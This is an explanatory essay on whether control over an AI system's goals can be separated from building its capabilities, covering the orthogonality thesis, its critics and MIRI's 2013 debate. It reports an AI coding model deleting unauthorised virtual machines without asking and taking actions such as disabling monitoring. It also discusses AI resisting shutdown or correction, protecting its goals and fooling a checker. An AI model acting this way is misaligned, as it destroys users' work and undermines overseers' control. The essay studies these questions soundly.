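# Can control over an AI system's goals be separated from building its capabilities?

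## What it would mean for goals and capabilities to be separable

Companies that build artificial intelligence try to make their systems better at tasks such as writing programs, answering medical questions and completing long projects. They also try to determine what the systems use those abilities for. Since the early 2000s, researchers have disagreed about how far these two efforts can be separated. If they can be, someone could build a highly capable system first and give it good goals later, with different people doing each part. If the two have to happen together, a laboratory that leaves the goals until last has made a mistake it may not be able to fix.

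A case from July 2026 shows the question in practice. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by 60.5 to 51.8 on a test of professional medical work and was markedly stronger in cybersecurity. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes a session in which a user authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped once the user objected.

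OpenAI also measured how often this sort of thing happens. It took the opening stretches of its own staff's coding sessions, had both models continue from the same points in a simulated environment, and had an automated monitor grade the final step for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely, and OpenAI never saw it reach level 4, which would mean acting on a broader misaligned plan. The company suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause. (A newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" badly enough that OpenAI held it back, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).)

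OpenAI may have one unfinished job here, or two. You could describe Sol as a good programmer whose priorities still need work. You could also say that a programmer who wipes the wrong machines is not yet a good one, and that the persistence behind this mistake is a large part of what makes a coding agent useful.

### Capability, goal, alignment, goal control

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by its success at tasks. The words "when it tries" matter because a system that scores low may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to do it but have something else steering its behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the related term "elicitation" for the performance you get if an AI is trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

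A *goal* is the outcome that a system's behaviour is directed towards, even when its first approach fails. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or desires. A thermostat has one, which a person set by hand. A trained model's goals, to the extent it has any, come from its training, and researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

*Goal control* means determining what a system pursues, not restraining it from outside. OpenAI serves Sol with classifiers that monitor the model as it generates text and can cut off an unsafe answer. These may prevent harm, but they don't change what the model pursues. Training the model not to overwrite a user's files, by contrast, is an attempt at goal control.

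*Alignment* is the state in which a system pursues what its designers or users intend, and also the work of getting there.

Sol's deletion of the machines is hard to classify in these terms. If Sol mistook machines 5, 6 and 7 for the right ones under other names, the failure was one of capability. If it detected the mismatch and went ahead because it prioritized finishing over having permission, the failure was one of alignment. OpenAI generally attributes such incidents in coding work to a mix of overeagerness to finish and reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. That points more toward alignment, but a short summary of one session is not enough to determine which failure occurred here.

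### How companies make a current model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the company runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that came next more probable. Nobody specifies which facts or skills the model should acquire. It learns grammar, chemistry and programming because they all help with prediction, and for the same reason it learns to continue text as a careful doctor or a con man would. A model that has only been pretrained may answer a question, or it may produce four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

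*Post-training* turns this into something people can use. In one method, imitation, people write or select good answers and the model trains on them. In another, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction becomes a score. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests, the score can come directly from the check. Such a score is called a *reward*, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

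Rewards can be very simple. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied whether models can work out what a vague user wants before starting work. Their reward was

R = αr − λT

where T is the number of turns of conversation before the model commits to a task, and r measures how highly it then ranks the user's true task among 15 candidates (1 for first place, 0 for last). In their evaluation α was 1.5 and λ was 0.02, and they trained with the same formula under other settings. A model that puts the right task first after five turns therefore earns 1.40. One that puts it eighth after a single turn earns 0.73. The formula contains no term for asking good questions, so if training produces a habit of asking them, it does so because asking pays. Equally, whatever the author of a reward leaves out, training has no reason to protect.

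Pretraining builds capabilities and post-training sets goals only roughly speaking, because post-training can shape both. OpenAI writes that reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, which are skills, and that the resulting ability to reason also lets them follow the company's guidelines. Instructions at the time of use also affect behaviour. OpenAI noticed that Sol's overreach could be more pronounced when its standing instructions stressed sustained persistence.

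### Five senses of "separable"

Goals and capabilities are separable, broadly, if someone can change, build or research one without a matching change in the other. This definition covers at least five different claims.

Goals and capabilities would be separable *in principle* if any ability could go with any goal. For example, an engineer can use skill at finding software flaws to patch them, and a thief can use the same skill to break in. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

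A system's goals and capabilities are separable *in design* if the system contains a part that holds its goals and that an engineer could replace. A traditional chess program has such a part. One routine searches through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions, so if an engineer reversed the scores, the same search would play to lose. Nobody wrote a scoring routine like this into a language model, whose parameters were all learned together during training. Whether researchers could still find something similar inside one is an empirical question.

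Goals and capabilities could also be separable *in time*, meaning that people could add goals after the abilities are already present. OpenAI's efforts to stop its models overwriting users' work are a modest example. The company gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions at the time of use. For GPT-5.6, it trained the caution in and dropped the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, a little below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both scored 0.44 when the test also required them to finish the task correctly. Both methods add the caution after pretraining, but neither prevents every overwrite.

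*In research*, controlling goals and building capabilities are separable if researchers can learn more about how to do one without learning more about how to do the other. Work on hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, shows why people doubt this. A method that reduces hallucination makes a model both more truthful and more competent. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) note in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to such work because it makes models more competent, unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

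There is some evidence on the other side, at least about measurement. Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on shopping tasks. Told exactly what to buy, all of them scored between 81 and 88 per cent. Starting from a vague request, they settled on the right product anywhere from 8 to 54 per cent of the time, where blind guessing would give about 7. Size did not put them in order either: among the Qwen3.5 models, the one with 9 billion parameters managed 16 per cent, the one with 35 billion managed 54, and the one with 397 billion managed 24. Evidently something varies between these models that the ordinary capability score misses. I would not call that something a goal, though

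A model may buy the wrong toy truck because it guessed too early what the user meant, even if it was serving the user as well as it could.

Finally, goals and capabilities might be separable *among people*, with a different group working on each. The Chinese company Alibaba built those Qwen models and released them for anyone to download. Dai and colleagues at Stanford then post-trained the smallest one to find out what users want. It improved but still did worse than humans. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety, alignment and post-training teams all work on Sol's overreach.

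Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if any goal can go with any ability, a finished language model may have no separate part that holds its goals and that an engineer could replace. A system that does have such a part still doesn't guarantee that developers can leave its goals until later. If the system is already capable and pursuing a bad goal, preventing the replacement would serve that goal. Carlsmith puts resistance to correction or shutdown first on his list of behaviours that could add up to humans losing control.

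Goals and capabilities can also be at least partly separable in time without being separable in design. Post-training changes what models do without anyone having to locate the part that holds their goals. The order in which a company works on the two tells us little about whether the research is separable, because a company can add human preferences after pretraining and find that the method for adding them also makes the model better at its tasks. Who can do the work depends partly on access. Outsiders can retrain a model only if they can download its parameters, however separable the two jobs may be scientifically.

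### When "aligned" means "able"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "alignment", which Jha and colleagues separate into three concepts. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible, so a chess program that loses is somewhat misaligned. Social Judiciousness concerns whether a system in its actual setting creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, and extra ability makes a misaligned system more dangerous without making it better aligned.

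The first usage appears in *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which lists competence, meaning the knowledge and skills a model needs for its intended purpose, as the first dimension of alignment.

If "aligned" means "does what the user intends", and users intend to succeed, then a more capable system counts as more aligned because it succeeds more often. This reasoning is valid, but it applies equally to any tool, such as a hammer. It makes goal control and capability inseparable by definition, so it gives no evidence about how AI systems work.

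It also leaves out part of what users intend. The user in the OpenAI session wanted a clean-up that was confined to three machines. Greater persistence helps with the clean-up but can work against keeping it within that limit. So even on the broad definition, "aligned" and "capable" overlap only partly, and they overlap most for tasks where the user cares only about success.

Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, counts six distinct problems that people call "the alignment problem", from avoiding takeover to making systems good at solving problems as specified. According to the essay, many mainstream researchers regard progress on the last of these as alignment work, while people in the core AI-risk community dismiss it as capabilities research presented as safety work. Grietzer proposes that both sides state how they think progress on reliable task performance bears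 on avoiding takeover. That seems right, since they would then be debating claims that evidence could count against rather than the meaning of "alignment".

When the target is fixed also matters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment should be assessed against intentions set beforehand, because it is easy to reconstruct an intention from the outcome. If machine 6 had held nothing of value, the same deletion might have passed for initiative, even though it would still have departed from the permission the user gave.

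### How to give goals, and which goals to give

Goal control is about how to give a system a goal, not which goal it should have, so it can succeed even when the goal is disastrous. Carlsmith gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. If the AI tries to do so, it has not "gone rogue" in his sense, because it is doing what its makers intended. He thinks discussions of alignment have too often conflated preventing AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with making sure things go well even if AIs don't do this.

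Grietzer doubts that engineers can develop a general method for pointing an AI at goals and leave the choice of goals entirely to whoever governs the technology, because a goal that is very hard to convey by one training method may be easy to convey by another. "Make these tests pass" translates directly into a reward, but "Don't do anything a colleague would mind" does not, and might be easier to convey through examples. Grietzer presents this as plausible and reports no experiment that establishes it. If it is true, choosing a training method also narrows the range of goals a laboratory can give an AI.

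The main views in the dispute answer different versions of the question. According to the orthogonality thesis, goals and capabilities are separable in principle, which by itself implies nothing about the other four senses. Advocates of Friendly AI, a term used from about 2000 to the mid-2010s for a highly capable AI designed to have good goals, held that those goals must be part of the design from the start. On that view, goals and capabilities are not separable in time, and the work is hard to divide among people. Those who expect to give a system its goals after it is capable think the two are separable in time, and often among people too. Researchers who regard goal control and capability as a single research problem think the two are not separable in research, though they can still fully accept the orthogonality thesis.

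## The view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals as its axes, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), and claims that more or less every point on it represents an agent that could exist. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so it doesn't include wisdom or good taste. Bostrom's deliberately silly examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible. He argues that we can't assume a superintelligent machine would be curious, kind or modest just because we associate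 those traits with wise people.

The "more or less" covers some real exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent couldn't function, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. These exclusions don't rule out the goal of making paperclips.

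### Possible, no harder, or likely

Even with those exceptions removed, people use the name for claims of very different strength.

The possibility claim is that, for any goal, there could be a highly intelligent mind with that goal. Bostrom's version and the basic version in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article by Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, are both possibility claims. The claim requires only one suitable design for each goal, so it can be true even if some designs may be unable to hold some goals. Yudkowsky's example is a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl, which can only care about its own sensory data and so couldn't easily care about, say, making diamonds.

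Yudkowsky also states a strong form, that an agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so no agent could be good at that. Making paperclips is easy enough to plan for, so on the strong form an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake wouldn't have to be twisted, inefficient or blind to something about itself. This is still a claim about designs, and it doesn't imply that an engineer using a particular training method would produce that agent as easily as any other.

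Another claim is that the systems people actually build will tend to have goals unrelated to how intelligent they are. The name "orthogonality thesis" can be read this way because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. Bostrom doesn't argue for this claim. He even suggests that some goals are more likely than others, because he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of making paperclips than one with human-like values.

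### The same forecasts with different values

Decision theorists describe a rational agent with a short formula. The agent considers each action open to it, works out how good the results would be on average, and picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is a possible outcome. P(o | a) is how probable the agent believes o is if it takes action a, and U(o), the utility, is a number for how much the agent wants o. The Σ means that you multiply the two for every outcome and add up the results.

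A hypothetical agent is in roughly the position of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't find the machines it had permission to delete. It can immediately delete the machines that seem most likely to be the right ones, or it can ask the user first. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | P if it deletes at once | P if it asks first | U if it only wants to finish | U if it also minds losing work |
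|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up done, nothing lost | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean-up done, someone's work lost | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1 | −5 |
| Clean-up not done | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's only goal is to finish, deleting at once scores 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 and asking scores 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.72, so it deletes. If it also aims to avoid losing work, deleting scores 0.60 − 1.75 = −1.15 and asking scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so it asks. The choice reverses even though the probabilities and the agent's knowledge of virtual machines stay the same.

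Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for a program with a separate utility function, because you could swap in any other. But he notes that neural networks and humans don't have a clear and separate utility function, and he spends most of his paper on these harder cases.

The formula assumes that the agent stores its forecasts and its values separately, so that someone can overwrite one column of the table without changing the rest. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on this assumption, observes that this clean separation is found in planning systems with a distinct world model, planner and reward. It also distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to change the goal of an AI that is already running. Overwriting a column is a change of the second kind. A language model may not store its values separately from its forecasts.

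The table also leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. Someone had to think to list lost work as an outcome, and to decide that losing work was five times as bad as finishing was good.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that collects as much reward as any agent could, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking a super-agent like it to design a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the super-agent would succeed, then the smaller machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself could never be built.

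To deny this, you'd have to find a goal that no efficient real machine could have. You'd then have to accept that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to build a machine with that goal, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong thinks these are extraordinarily strong claims, and for a goal like making paperclips, it's hard to disagree.

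He turns next to AIs about as able as a person. If people can build these at all, he argues, they can give them a very wide range of goals. Human goals already vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI could presumably have any goal that some human has had. To get beyond that range, Armstrong uses the fact that people will pursue almost anything as a means. Someone with a gun to their head will push buttons in a strange order and do it with all their usual skill. So put the threatened person and the gunman into one program: a capable part that cares about its own survival, and a simple part that measures progress towards some goal and punishes the capable part if there isn't any. The program as a whole then works towards whatever the simple part measures. (This only works for goals that the simple part can measure, and only if the capable part can't fool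 it. Both are serious limits in practice.)

The last step extends the argument to AIs that outdo people at nearly everything. Armstrong considers the objection that the process of building a superintelligence would push it towards one of a few goals, whatever its makers wanted. He replies that the makers would foresee this and try to prevent it, since they'd want the machine to share their goals. For the objection to hold, all of them would have to fail. Even if they did, their mistakes could just as well make the goals more varied.

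His best argument, I think, concerns what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each action would lead to and picks the action that serves G best. Together they make a superintelligence with goal G. In terms of the table, the Oracle supplies the probabilities and the other AI supplies the utilities. So anyone who denies the thesis for superintelligence has to say that no such Oracle could exist. They might think, for example, that anything clever enough to be an Oracle would have goals of its own and shade its answers to suit them. But they would then have to explain why accurate predictions could be available for some goals and not others.

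Armstrong claims only to have raised the likelihood that the thesis holds for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He falls back on a weaker statement, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's possible final goals.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky's thought experiment is meant to support the strong form as well. Suppose an alien credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We'd have no special trouble working out how to make many. We could estimate how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and search for plans that produce more. We'd still harvest food, because hungry people make fewer paperclips, and we'd do science where it helped.

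The payment explains why we would do this planning, but the planning itself is only about how to make paperclips. Yudkowsky therefore argues that there could be an agent that does the same planning without being paid, because it wants paperclips. On the strong form of this view, the agent could be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be if we were paid.

He says the strong form would be false in two cases. The first is if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this defect also made it less intelligent. A superintelligence that was paid to make paperclips would then do better than one that wanted them. The second is if it were especially hard for an agent to make sure that it goes on wanting paperclips.

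That seems like the right test, but the story doesn't apply it. The paid humans keep working because of ordinary human goals, and nobody needs to worry that they'll stop wanting to be rich. The thought experiment shows that skill transfers to almost any goal held as a means. It doesn't show whether a reflective agent would stay devoted to paperclips as an end, which is the question most of the critics start with.

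### Would a very intelligent agent see what is right?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. They can also accept the orthogonality thesis, unless they believe both that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it. If both claims were true, a paperclip maximiser that kept getting more intelligent would eventually realise that paperclips don't matter and stop making them.

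Those additions are worth taking seriously. A machine that could take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics. Mathematical truths, like moral ones, can't be seen or touched. People discover them by reasoning, so a better reasoner would presumably discover more of them. If moral truths are similar, it would be odd for the machine to master every subject except morality. Some philosophers have also argued that morality follows from agency itself. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents.

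An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit also suggests that a goal can be a mistake. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He isn't confused about the calendar, and he knows that the agony will hurt. Many people still feel that something has gone wrong with his reasoning.

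Bostrom grants most of this. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at predicting and planning, which is all the thesis means by intelligence. A machine might be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths. Or it might grasp them but act on some stronger desire.

Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what people would say about justice, because that's a factual question about people. It would use the answer to choose what to do only where the answer affected the number of paperclips. Refusing to call such a machine intelligent, or to say that it "truly understands" morality, wouldn't make it any less able to do things like surround a star with solar collectors.

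So the realist argument overturns the thesis only if not caring about morality makes an agent worse at other things, like chemistry or strategy. I don't see why it would. The comparison with mathematics counts against the argument, because getting calculus wrong leads to bridges that fall down, whereas an agent can be wrong about what matters and still make accurate predictions. For example, the man who doesn't care about Tuesdays correctly expects to be in a lot of pain on Tuesday.

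### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis if "intelligence" means skill at reaching a given goal, but they object to how people use it. In their reconstruction, the standard argument that AI could end the human species has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

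These critics think the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the argument. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape our control, they imagine something with general intelligence like ours, only more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it's worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that a pleasant afternoon matters more than winning, and lose on purpose. A superintelligence with this ability might reconsider its goal of making paperclips. If it lacks the ability, it is unclear how it could get from playing chess to taking over the world.

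They imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. To be dangerous, it must be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they say the thesis holds only if the program can't have certain other thoughts, such as that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

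A defender doesn't have to draw the line there, because the program can have all of these thoughts. Being turned off would affect its probability of winning, so the formula takes that into account when scoring an action. Whether bribery is honourable makes no difference to the score unless somebody would punish the program for it. So the program could fully understand that bribery is dishonourable and still bribe its opponent. It keeps trying to win at Go because of the content of U, not because it is unable to think about other things.

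Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation. They answer that this is an extra assumption which needs its own defence. That's fair, but they also need an extra assumption, that an agent which reflects on its goals will tend to replace them with better ones. Their illustration doesn't support it. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general has revised only an instrumental goal, because she still wants to win the war.

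People sometimes change their final goals. Those who decide to have a child, for example, often expect to end up caring about the child in a way they don't yet. Bostrom gives cases in which an AI might change its final goals too, such as to make others trust its promises, or because a goal takes up more memory than it's worth. But he expects agents to protect their final goals by default, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to be killed. I think Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence leaves room for goals to change, and that defenders can't rule this out by definition, but their argument lacks a reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

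### Taylor on values that change with understanding

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) argues mainly against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and its objection does not depend on there being any moral truth to find. Jessica Taylor expects an agent's values to change as it becomes more intelligent, but doesn't expect all agents to end up with the same values. Taylor calls this relationship oblique because it would be slanted on Bostrom's graph.

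One argument is that no real agent can compute the expected-utility formula in a complicated world. Real agents approximate, and the less able ones tend to have inconsistent preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, in which case a trader could charge them a little for each swap until they were back to the drink they started with. More intelligent agents should be better at noticing and resolving such inconsistencies. Resolving them means changing what the agent wants, so for these agents intelligence and values don't vary independently.

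Taylor also points out that we state goals in terms of some picture of the world, and that learning changes the picture. "Paperclip" is a clear enough idea to someone who thinks about desks and bits of wire, but it may be much less natural to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Such a mind would have to translate its old goal into the new terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to do this.

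Bostrom mentions the same possibility in a footnote, but describes it as a change in how the agent represents its goal rather than in the goal itself. The better description probably depends on the goal. People still wanted to drink the same stuff after they learned that water is made of molecules, and I'd guess that a goal about paperclips would survive a similar change. Goals like "human welfare" and "what the user would want" are more worrying, because many translations into the agent's new concepts would fit everything we've said about them so far but differ on new cases. If that's right, Taylor's objection matters most for the goals that people would most like to give an AI.

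Another argument is that you can trade beliefs against values without changing what an agent does. Suppose an agent thinks there's a 1 in 5 chance that a machine holds unsaved work. It scores deleting the machine at −6 if there is unsaved work and +1 if there isn't, and scores asking first at 0 either way. Deleting has an expected score of 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the agent asks. A second agent puts the chance at 1 in 3 but cares half as much about everything that happens in that case, so it scores deleting unsaved work at −3. Its expected score for deleting is about −0.33, so it asks too. The second agent gives the bad case twice as much weight relative to the good one but has half as much at stake there, so the differences cancel and the two agents will agree about every choice.

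Someone who saw only the agents' choices could never tell which agent was which. That is uncomfortable because much of what we know about AI systems comes from watching what they do. A similar question arises about Sol, which may have deleted the wrong machines because it misjudged the facts or because it cared too little about permission.

Even so, each agent in my example keeps its beliefs separate from its values. The trade shows that an observer can't recover the split from choices alone, but it doesn't show that there is no split. An observer who could also check the agents' forecasts against the facts would learn more. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about limited computation, which seems right to me.

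Taylor's argument does cast some doubt on Yudkowsky's story about the aliens, though. In the story, humans make paperclips because they have a strange belief, that aliens will pay for them, rather than a strange value. Taylor responds that intelligent people would keep revising such beliefs, for instance about which aliens are honest and what they would count as a paperclip. If beliefs and values are as interchangeable as the story requires, we might expect people to revise their values too.

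Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, so almost fully convergent, but admits to being unsure what question this answers. I wouldn't put any weight on the number. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks whether much changes in practice, since alignment seems as important as ever if superintelligences could end up with different values and we'd endorse only some of them. Alignment could even be harder. Yudkowsky reports, though he isn't certain of the quotation, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals are stable in powerful AIs that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

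### What training and competition favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, agrees with Taylor that values change as intelligence grows. It adds that they change in a particular direction, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nick Land. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist somewhere, and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that we shouldn't expect training, self-improvement and competition in the real world to produce one.

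Suppose two systems compete for the same computers. One has the goal of making paperclips, and learns physics because it helps make them. The other has the goal of learning and keeping its options open. The paperclip system has to preserve the meaning of "paperclip" whenever its picture of the world changes, and reject improvements that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to its goal. It has to do this while competing with rivals that don't have this extra work. If the work uses resources, then over a long enough competition the surviving systems will be those that value intelligence for its own sake.

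The essay's main evidence is human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and curiosity and the desire for status were useful means to that. We now use birth control to have fewer children, and we build particle colliders out of curiosity. The means seem to have turned into ends and become much more abstract.

Current models may show a mild version of this. OpenAI suspects that Sol's overreach comes partly from its greater persistence. Persistence helps with almost any long task, so training that rewards finished tasks would tend to reinforce it. But a persistent model is still very different from a system whose highest goal is intelligence.

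Yudkowsky's article already gives the standard reply that a paperclip maximiser can value learning as a means, exactly as far as learning helps it make paperclips. It can therefore do whatever its curious rival does to win, for as long as they compete. The essay answers that this shows only that the paperclip system could keep up, not that its motives would hold together under pressure for long enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much keeping the paperclip goal would handicap the system, and nobody has measured that. My guess is that the handicap would be small for a system able to run an economy.

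One commenter objects that ants do extremely well without being clever, and suggests that a world of cheap, fast-copying programs might also favour huge numbers of simple ones over a few intelligent ones. A system with a stupid goal might also have to win only once, if it then shut down all its competitors. The essay admits that its view depends on whether this could happen. It replies that staying in control forever would also take a lot of thinking. That is probably true, but a paperclip maximiser could do that thinking as a means to making paperclips.

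AI models today also go through a different kind of selection from the one the essay describes. Companies keep the models that pass their tests and that customers will pay for. This could favour an interest in learning, or whatever makes a good impression on testers.

The essay says what evidence would change its author's mind, such as more capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. It also acknowledges that its conclusion isn't comforting, because a machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would have no more use for humans than one that wanted paperclips.

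### What survives, and what it says about practice

The possibility claim holds up well against these criticisms. Müller and Cannon accept it for the kind of intelligence Bostrom had in mind, and the essay on selection pressure accepts it outright. Taylor has some doubts, mainly because badly inconsistent preferences may limit how intelligent an agent can become, but a desire for paperclips isn't inconsistent. Moral realists could still be right that understanding morality changes what any agent wants, but they would have to show that an agent that didn't care about morality would be less capable, which they haven't yet done.

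I consider the strong form unproven. It holds by construction for an agent whose utility function is a separate component, but it may or may not hold for systems that learn everything together, have limited computing power and can reflect on themselves. Yudkowsky cites formal work on agents that can modify themselves, in which the designer can choose any utility function. As of early 2017, though, the computing time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about, which made them far too slow to run in practice.

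None of these arguments gives much support to the claim that real systems will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. Developers don't pick minds at random, as they would have to for an argument people sometimes make from the number of possible goals. It holds that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad one. Armstrong expects developers to use specific methods and to aim at a narrow part of the space of goals, and we can't infer from the size of the space how good their aim is.

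This is also the weakest step in the argument that Müller and Cannon reconstruct, even if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but how worried we should be depends on how likely the dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are.

The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal doesn't establish how hard it is to give an AI system a chosen goal. It would be true if a laboratory got the goal it wanted every time it trained a model, and also if the laboratory tried just as hard and got a different goal on each attempt. It is therefore no evidence of which case is closer to OpenAI's. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings, even if we already knew how to build the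 intelligence. It doesn't imply that it would be hard, either. Experiments that change a model's behaviour without changing its skills are much better evidence of the difficulty.

Armstrong thinks that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that they will have to work on a system's goals, because intelligence alone won't produce good ones. A laboratory could accept this completely and still plan to start on the goals after the system is capable.

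## The view that good goals must be designed in from the start

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent years arguing that such a laboratory would fail. In his view, work on goals cannot wait until the capabilities are built, because the way people build a system largely determines whether anyone can give it good goals later. He defended this view in October 2013 at a meeting about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he worked. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, mostly took his side. The sceptics were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements, which all five approved, and a 62-page transcript that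 it had edited and partly paraphrased.

Karnofsky had summarised the institute's reasoning a year earlier in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, whose title uses MIRI's old name. In his summary, the institute made the argument from the number of possible goals and added that a theory of how to give an AI good goals has to be ready before the first powerful AGI. At the meeting, Yudkowsky gave a different reason to think that developers who start late will do a bad job of giving an AI good goals.

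### Places where any method will do

Yudkowsky never had much hope that he could make an AGI project's system safe by giving the project some results when it was about to destroy the world. He thought the project would have to have taken safety that seriously from the start. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a friendly one, and though he thought one might exist, he wasn't counting on it.

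This doesn't mean that every line of code has to concern goals. A team that begins with a design for a friendly AI will find places in it where any method will do, or where it has "freedom of means", as Yudkowsky put it in MIRI's transcript. One example is a part that supplies mathematical proofs. If a simple program can check each proof, nobody needs to know how the first part found it. (He made an exception for a prover that is itself a hostile superintelligence and can break out of the computer that confines it.)

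A team that builds every part of a system with whatever works, and only then tries to add good goals, is in a worse position than one that designs for those goals from the start. Dozens of parts may each influence what the system does, with no single set of goals designed to govern them all. Yudkowsky thought such a team could perhaps reuse individual pieces in a friendly design, but probably not the architecture.

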